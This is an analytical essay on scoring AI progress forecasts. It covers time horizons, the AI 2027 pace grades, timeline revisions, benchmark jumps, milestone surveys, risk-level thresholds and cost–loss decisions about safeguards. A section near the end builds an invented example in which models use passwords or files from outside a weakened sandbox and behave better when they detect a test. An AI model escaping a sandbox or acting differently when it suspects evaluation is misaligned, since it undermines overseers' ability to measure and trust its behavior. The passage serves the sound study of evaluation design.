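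Her January median was a third of a doubling above the trend value of 19 hours, while 100 hours is 2.4 doublings above it. If the outcome is 100 hours, she will have had the direction right but predicted only a seventh of the departure from the trend. Against the faster trend since 2023, which gave 36 hours, even her direction would be wrong. So far, though, the 100 hours is only another of her own forecasts.

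Part of Cotra's argument for such a high number concerns the scale. Fixing a simple bug is a single one-hour task, but most year-long software projects can be split into pieces, so an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much longer projects by dividing them up. The time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take instead of one person.

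The forecast doesn't resolve until December 31, but the time horizon has very probably grown faster than the long-run trend. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reported in July that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. With a doubling time of 188 days, a time horizon of five hours in mid-January would have reached only about nine hours by July.

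It is much less clear how far above the trend the time horizon is. The best models had reached the limit of METR's test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The updated test includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In January, Cotra had expected that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, and that these would somewhat change what the test measured.

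Indirect estimates of time horizons vary widely. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index to reconstruct an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. The 50 percent horizon would be longer, and so above Cotra's median. But in the same comparison, Naam put the 80 percent horizon on real work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes. Even on METR's own tasks, time horizons depend on how analysts estimate human working times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, enough to move a model from 18 hours to between 23 and 26.

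### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Cotra's reference value was a trend. For the AI Futures Project, it was the organization's own scenario. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. The project has since graded the scenario with a pace multiplier:

pace = speed of progress in reality / speed of progress in the scenario

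A pace of 1 means that actual progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For a quantity that grows steadily, the pace is the reciprocal of the gain ratio, so a pace of 0.65 means that the scenario's gain was 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times the actual gain.

A pace below 1 means that progress was slower than the scenario, but the scenario was so fast that progress can still have been faster than its earlier trend. In 2025, time horizons grew faster than they had historically and still fell behind the graph published with the scenario. The forecasters may also have been right, because they thought reality would probably be slower than the scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later.

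AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 percent in February 2026. The individual results were very uneven:

| Indicator | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

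On SWE-Bench Verified, AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a gain ratio of 5.2. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

The 80 percent time horizon got two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the model behind the scenario. Progress was therefore either much slower than forecast or slightly faster, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

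The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the project averaged by category to keep that one subject from counting for so much. That is a sensible reason, but someone who weighted the predictions equally could have reported much faster progress from the same data.

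Revising the starting estimate can also change the measured pace of progress. The scenario included predictions of uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers. The project later decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it thought at the time. As an invented example, suppose the original estimate for early 2025 was 1.3, the revised estimate is 1.1, and the estimate for the end of the year is 1.3. Uplift would have risen by 0.2 from the revised starting estimate, but would show no progress from the original one. The project's estimates for the end of 2025 were similar to its original estimates for the start of the scenario, which is the main reason this indicator was behind pace.

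In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the indicators and the averaging method. The update had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-Bench Verified was far behind, and the computing predictions for late 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up since February may come from the change in indicators.

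The uncertainty matters because the forecasters use the pace to predict dates. By their calculation, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 percent and in early 2028 at 60 percent. A pace also can't be used to score predicted events that don't happen. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of it.

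### Revising the dates

Members of the project have also repeatedly revised their own forecasts, moving their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for two milestones. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

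| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year.

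The August revision was slight, but the November one was large. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name a METR report as the biggest single cause of the November revision. The report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

Frequent revisions don't show that a forecaster is careless, since new evidence should change a forecast. In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of whether forecasters use evidence efficiently. If someone repeatedly forecasts the same event, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the earlier ones. A forecaster who knows in April that she will probably choose an earlier date in August should choose it in April. The test fits the equation

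revision = *a* + *b* × previous revision + error

and checks whether *a* and *b* are both zero. A positive *b* means that a revision in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction, which suggests that the forecaster reacts to news too slowly. Nordhaus found this pattern in many economic forecasts.

If the changes during 2025 count as one revision, the AI Futures Project's series has four: later, earlier, slightly earlier and much earlier. Of the three pairs of neighboring revisions, two continue in the same direction and one reverses. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least two of the three pairs would match half the time. Even if every revision went the same way, it would take six to make chance an unlikely explanation, since six would all match by chance 1 time in 32. The series therefore can't show whether the forecasters react too slowly.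 Having two forecasters hardly helps, because they work together and respond to the same evidence.

The forecasts in the series also aren't all about the same question, since the milestone in the table changes between April and August. In August the forecasters made explicit that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown, though some had already been assuming this.

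A forecast date can also move later when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone thinks that a milestone has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't arrived already, and that her median is four years away. If a year passes without it, her median will still be four years away, so the date will have moved a year later. Over many milestones, large moves earlier when one arrives offset these small moves later. A test that uses only milestones still in the future leaves out those large moves, so it will tend to find predictable revisions even in good forecasts. This effect may explain some of the moves to later dates in 2025, but it can't explain the moves to earlier dates in 2026.

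### The acceleration of 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the November revision, gave an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

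From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They had assumed in the model that AI would accelerate AI research, so the error was in the size of the speed-up. But at the bottom of METR's range, AI could be speeding up progress by a factor of no more than 1.3, which would be less surprising.

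By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although uplift had been behind pace in the February grading.

The size of Anthropic's acceleration also depends on how analysts fit the trend. METR estimated that growth in Anthropic's capability index sped up 1.9-fold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

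nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, questions the cause. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method later. If so, the acceleration is real, but it gives less reason to expect that AI will keep speeding up its own development.

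Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

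That ratio is so high partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average decline over the whole period, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, is a fairer baseline than the slow years alone. The recent decline is three to four times as fast as that average, instead of seven times as fast as the slow years.

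Measurement problems might also have affected the shape of the curve. Ord worries that the shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it would have distorted the earlier slope more than the recent one.

Whether AI progress accelerated in 2026 also depends on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a December METR note about why the loss data break from their trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index, MCI, do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

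Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems. According to Mowshowitz, that training accounts for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The two kinds of measure can therefore show opposite results for the same period. In 2024, the capability index sped up while loss barely moved, and in 2026, loss sped up while the index stayed on its trend. A forecast of "faster progress" can be scored only if it names the measure.

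None of these measures shows the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* gave as its best guess for 2026 or 2027, though the forecast period has a year left. The reasoning was that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and couldn't keep up that pace once it took a large share of their total computing power.

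Some forecasters anticipated an acceleration. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report, although their figure is for overall progress and therefore implies a larger effect. Outsiders had no public series in which to forecast the sevenfold change in loss, because OpenAI kept its loss figures private until November. The closest the August update comes to a forecast is Brendan Halstead's remark that a rumored backlog of pretraining improvements might produce above-trend progress in 2026. He made the remark about six months after the bend in METR's fitted line, and he gave a direction but no size.

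## What forecasts of jumps, milestones and risk levels show

A jump is a change much larger than the recent trend implies, so predicting one is a claim about size as well as direction. To score such predictions, an analyst first sets a cut-off, such as a rise at least twice as large as the trend projection. The analyst then counts hits (jumps the forecaster predicted), misses (jumps the forecaster didn't predict) and false alarms (predicted jumps that didn't happen). Measuring how well the forecaster predicted the size of the jumps that occurred is useful only after this count.

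Suppose the trend implies a 10-point rise on each of 20 benchmarks. Sixteen rise by 10 points and four jump by 40. A careful forecaster predicts a 40-point rise on five benchmarks, three of which do jump, and a 10-point rise on the others. An alarmist predicts a 40-point rise on all 20.

| | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3 | 4 |
| Misses | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2 | 16 |
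| Peirce score | 0.63 | 0 |
| Average error on the four jumps | 7.5 points | 0 points |
| Average error on all 20 benchmarks | 4.5 points | 24 points |

The alarmist scores perfectly when judged only on the four jumps, even though her forecasts don't distinguish one benchmark from another. Someone who predicts a disaster every year would look just as good if people checked the forecasts only after disasters. The size score for jumps is therefore worth reporting only alongside the number of false alarms.

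Forecasts of very unlikely jumps are hard to score. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She gave 5 percent to AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, 2.5 percent to AI that could survive without people, and 0.5 percent to a permanent loss of control over AI. If none of these happens, her average Brier score will be 0.003, and someone who ruled out all four will score 0. That difference wouldn't show that ruling them out was wiser, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. The four forecasts also count as little more than one, because her main route to each of the last three starts with automated AI research.

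### Before and after o3

During the AI Digest survey, the o3 announcement raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 went from around 30 percent too low before the announcement to around 10 percent too high after it, compared with the actual score of 40.7. These differences are probably in percentage points, because a forecast 30 percent lower in relative terms would have been 28.5, and the earlier median was below o3's 24.

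| | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast | about 11% | about 51% |
| Outcome | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Gain ratio | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Error of the median forecast | 30 points | 10 points |
| Error of a no-change forecast | 39 points | 17 points |

Both groups were right that the score would rise. The score passed the first group's median within weeks, while the second group expected too much further progress. If another jump had meant a doubling of o3's score, to 48 percent, the second group's median would have been a false alarm. Even so, the news reduced the error by two-thirds.

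The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey made the same mistake as the second group. In May 2025, the analyst expected the score to end the year clearly above 50 percent and thought even a forecast of 75 percent would have been reasonable. The analyst later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3.

The comparison is a natural experiment in which different people answered before and after the announcement, and those who answered late may have been more optimistic about AI anyway. The organizers also took several weeks to update some of the survey's reference figures, so some later respondents may have started from old values.

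One jump also doesn't show that forecasters were too cautious in general. Cotra registered her forecasts about a week before the announcement, and they were too high on most benchmarks, though not on FrontierMath.

FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 appeared, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare o3's score with. ARC-AGI had a longer history. François Chollet, who created it, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that the best score had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent. A version of o3 then scored 75.7 percent, and one using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5 percent. That is a jump by any sensible cut-off. But the same model caused the jumps on both benchmarks, so a forecaster who missed both was surprised by a single event.

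### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a newer benchmark in the same series jumped in 2026, and this time forecasts made shortly before the jump are available. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games that come without instructions, rules or stated goals, so an AI system has to work out how to win. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a human baseline.

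Every leading model tested at the benchmark's launch in March scored below 1 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The July figure below comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figure from *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

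| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Whether the rise between July and September was exceptional depends on the scale. It was 55 points, compared with 7 points between March and July, so a cut-off of 20 points would count only the later rise as a jump. In log-odds, the two rises were almost equal, at 3.0 and 2.8, although the later one took less time.

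The size of a jump also depends on the test setup. OpenAI reports in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the games used for the official ranking. Zeng and colleagues had already reported about 99 percent on the public games in July, using older models and software they built for the task. Some of the jump may therefore reflect how well each model handles the standard setup, where it can carry forward only its own visible notes.

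In spring 2026, people on the play-money prediction site Manifold were betting on when a model would pass 50 percent. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave these probabilities:

| Deadline | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | 15% | no | 0.02 |
| Before January 2027 | 52% | yes | 0.23 |
| Before July 2027 | 81% | yes | 0.04 |

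GPT-6 Astra passed 50 percent by September 3, 2026. The forecast's median was around the end of December, less than four months late. The single date at the top of the page was September 14, 2028, about two years late. That date appears to be an average, which a small chance of a very late arrival can move by years. Scoring the forecast by that date alone would have seriously underrated it. Only 26 people had traded on the question, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

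A second question had no clear answer even after the scores came out. In the spring, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave a 16 percent chance that some model would score at or above the human baseline of 100 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but not with the standard one. If the adapted setup counts, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.71. If it doesn't, and no model reaches 100 percent on the standard setup by the end of the year, the Brier score is 0.03.

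ARC Prize also changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human player to the median player while people were betting. The change raised scores by only about half a point, but at least one trader sold because of it.

Before the launch, ARC Prize informally forecast that even when AI systems solved a game, they might need many more actions than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The forecast was wrong about the direction, but it gave no probability or number, so nobody can score it further.

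### Milestone dates

The longest record of milestone forecasts began in 2016, when the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would be feasible. Levermore checked the results six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the forecasts implied about nine. Some of his judgments were subjective, and he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

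The researchers' Brier score was 0.19. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored with different dates.

| Dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.19 |
| All 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| All 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26 and 0.27 |
| Shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

If the researchers had generally been too cautious or too optimistic, moving every date the same way should have improved their score. None of the four shifts did. But Levermore treated each forecast as 10, 50 or 90 percent, usually by rounding down. A task with a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten counted as 10 percent. This rounding makes the researchers look more cautious than they were and makes small differences between the scores unreliable.

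Shuffling the dates tests whether the researchers knew which tasks AI would master first. Levermore tried only one shuffle, an unlucky one. His counts imply that the average shuffle would score about 0.27 and that only about 3 percent of shuffles would do as well as the real forecasts. This is better evidence of knowledge about particular tasks than the AI Digest survey, which has only four percentage benchmarks. But the 3 percent figure wrongly assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in text generation and coding and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

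The researchers also did only modestly better than a simple rule. Someone who expected nine milestones and gave every task the same 28 percent chance would have scored 0.22.

The wording of a milestone question can change the answer. When the survey asked for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was 10 years away. When it asked for the probability that AI could do this within 10 years, the median was 27.5 percent. An organizer could make the same group's forecasts look early or late by choosing one form of question. In a sample of ten such pairs, Levermore found that asking for a probability implied a later date than asking for a year in five pairs, an earlier date in two and the same date in three.

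It can also be hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached. In January 2026, Cotra gave roughly a 20 percent chance that by the end of the year AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After AI systems proved dozens of specialized theorems, she decided that her forecast had clearly been too cautious, but when she looked more closely she found the case more ambiguous, as she explains in her later review for Planned Obsolescence. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.64 if she judges that the milestone was reached and 0.04 if she judges that it was not.

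### Risk levels as forecasting questions

OpenAI's policy for tracking catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, originally rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The AI Digest survey asked whether each rating would go up by the end of 2025.

| Risk | Change | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.1600 |
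| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | category removed | none |

If a probability above 50 percent counts as a prediction of "yes", the median respondent was right on two of the three questions that had an answer. Yet the mean Brier score is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The two correct forecasts were cautious, so they lowered the mean by less than the wrong one raised it. With only three questions, neither result is strong evidence about forecasting skill.

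The missing fourth question could have changed the comparison. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its rating at medium, the mean score would have been 0.233, better than the score for answering 50 percent. If it had instead raised the rating to high, the mean would have been 0.283.

When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed the category and replaced the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category with a narrower one for biological and chemical dangers. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the change to leave the old question without a valid answer, but the question eventually resolved as "yes". OpenAI had raised the other two ratings before the rewrite, for its Deep Research and o3-mini models.

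A company decides what each risk level means, which tests to run, how to interpret borderline results and when to release a model that would change the rating. It can also raise a rating as a precaution before the evidence is clear. Forecasters therefore have to predict the company's behavior as well as the model's abilities. Some respondents, for example, argued that OpenAI had reasons not to report higher risks.

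Epoch AI doubts that this explains the error on biological and other weapons, since the same argument applies to the other categories. It thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much language models could help people without expertise. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by helping someone with basic training create a known type of threat, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 probably met that condition.

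### Forecasts of biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute studied this danger in more detail in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

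Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Most participants' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and forecasters had made a similar error about the mathematical olympiad.

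Nobody can check the fivefold increase in risk in the same way. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, the Brier score will be 0.000009 for a forecast of 0.3 percent and 0.000225 for a forecast of 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, epidemics of this kind would happen about once every 67 years, so decades without one would fit either forecast.

A later survey, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists, gives some reason to doubt the size of the increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the risk in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3 percent, not 1.5. The forecasters were a different group, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two surveys aren't a before-and-after test. But if experts generally believed that this ability multiplied the risk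 by five, the second median should probably have been higher.

Parry and colleagues could also check a forecast against a randomized trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

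| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The difference in outcomes was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI made novices worse. But the large benefit forecasters expected did not appear. The virologists were much less accurate than the superforecasters about how many novices would succeed, but the gap between the two medians was similar for both groups, so the superforecasters had little or no advantage in predicting how much AI would help.

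Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and OpenAI's risk rating, and overestimated it in the laboratory trial. These results can all be correct, because knowing how to fix an experiment is different from carrying it out, and the trial used models released before GPT-5.2. Direction therefore has to be scored separately for each indicator, not for "biological risk from AI" as a whole.

Learning the result changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

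### When a risk indicator falls

Risk indicators can also improve. In an invented example, a company deliberately weakens a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and measures how often its models use passwords or files from outside it. An older model does so in 40 percent of scenarios and its successor in 3 percent. Since such rates can also rise, a correct forecast of "down" would be some evidence of skill.

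The size of the fall depends on the reference value. Compared with the older model, the rate fell by 37 percentage points, to about a thirteenth of its earlier level. If another of the company's recent models had already scored 3.2 percent, the rate barely changed from that model's.

The fall also wouldn't show how much the models' behavior had improved outside tests. If models behave better when they detect signs of a test, the rate may fall partly because they have become better at detecting tests.

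As an extreme case, suppose the newer model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. An overall misbehavior rate of 3 percent would then mean that it misbehaves in 75 percent of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. The overall rate alone can't rule this out. Anyone writing a question about such a rate should therefore also ask for the rate among scenarios in which the model voiced no suspicion, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

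## Which decisions depend on direction and which on size

People who have to act on a forecast care less about its accuracy than about how well their decisions turn out. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, therefore proposed scoring forecasts by their average value to a decision maker who uses them. In a later paper, they noted that meteorologists already used decision theory in this way, while standard economics textbooks hardly mentioned it. They also discussed when investors could profit from predictable stock returns after trading costs. On this view, whether direction or size matters more depends on the decision.

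### The cost–loss rule

The simplest model of such a decision dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains it for users of weather forecasts. Protection costs *C* whether or not the bad event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss *L*. If the probability of the event is *q*, going unprotected costs *qL* on average, so protection is cheaper when *C* is less than *qL*:

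act if *q* > *C*/*L*

Richardson cites estimated cost–loss ratios (*C*/*L*) of 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain. A council with the first ratio should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5 percent, even when ice probably won't form.

The rule still works if protection is only partial, but *L* is then the part of the loss that protection prevents. Someone who especially fears a large loss should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, because they would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

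### Safeguards for the next model

Suppose a company plans to release an AI model in nine months. The model may cross a capability level at which the company's policy requires safeguards. These take nine months to build, so the company has to decide now whether to start. Building them costs 1, and the loss if the model crosses the level without them is 5. Forecasters put the chance of crossing at 35 percent.

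The company should build the safeguards, even though "it probably won't cross" is the right directional call. Not building costs 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 on average, compared with 1 for building. The 35 percent probability is above the cost–loss ratio of 20 percent. Over 100 decisions like this one, always building would cost 100 and never building would cost about 175, even though the safeguards would be unnecessary about 65 times.

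With other costs, the same forecast can justify the opposite decision:

| Cost of safeguards | Loss without them | Share of loss they prevent | Build if chance is above | Best choice at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | all | 20% | build |
| 2 | 5 | all | 40% | don't build |
| 1 | 2.5 | all | 40% | don't build |
| 1 | 5 | half | 40% | don't build |
| 1 | 50 | all | 2% | build |

The company also needs a forecast of how well the safeguards will work, since halving their effectiveness changes the best choice. For government planning, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking what would happen under different policies, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help officials judge whether a particular policy would change that chance.

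The company could also wait for better evidence. Suppose the loss of 5 consists of 1 for building the safeguards late and 4 for holding the model back for nine months. If the company waits three months before deciding and then builds, the model will be three months late, a loss of about 1.3. If the new evidence is right 90 percent of the time, both when the model will cross and when it won't, the average loss from waiting is 0.98, slightly less than the loss from building now. If the evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the average loss from waiting is 1.13. The company should wait only if it expects the evidence to improve a great deal.

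### A real threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the rewritten version, quotes the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the threshold by removing the obstacles that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets without human help, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities on its own.

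According to the same commentary, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers security controls, along with safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model to outsiders. The response is the same however far the model is above the High threshold, unless it reaches Critical. The people preparing the safeguards therefore need the probability of reaching each level, rather than an estimate of how capable the model will be.

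The wording leaves room for judgment about what counts as "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant". The commentary calls the threshold vague and warns that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. In that case, some of the loss would come before AI crossed the threshold, and a company that prepared only for the crossing would be too late.

OpenAI had rated the cyber capabilities of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and in a 2026 announcement it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. That is a much weaker claim than saying that a model has probably crossed the Critical threshold, but it is enough to make precautions sensible if the possible loss is many times greater than the burden of taking them.

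### What a forecaster with only one skill can add

Suppose forecasters A and B each predict which of 100 models will cross the level, and 35 do. Both are right 73 times, but they make different mistakes.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings called correctly | 28 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
| False alarms | 20 of 65 | 13 of 65 |
| Share that crossed after a call of "will cross" | 58% | 62% |
| Share that crossed after a call of "won't cross" | 13% | 21% |

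The next table gives the total cost over the 100 models if a company builds safeguards only when the forecaster says "will cross". An unprotected crossing still costs 5.

| Cost of safeguards | Always build | Never build | Follow A | Follow B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 175 | 83 | 104 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 175 | 155 | 155 |
| 3 | 300 | 175 | 179 | 172 |

When safeguards cost 1, B's calls are worthless to the company. Even after she says "won't cross", the chance of crossing is 21 percent, just above the cost–loss ratio of 20 percent, so the company should build the safeguards anyway. When safeguards cost 3, the ratio rises to 60 percent and A's calls become worthless, because the chance of crossing is only 58 percent even after A predicts it.

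The forecasters tie when safeguards cost 2.5, half the loss. A false alarm then wastes 2.5, and a miss costs 2.5 more than building the safeguards would have. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy measures performance when, as here, both kinds of mistake are equally costly. A hit rate is therefore also a decision-based score, but for a cost–loss ratio of one half, which few real decisions have.

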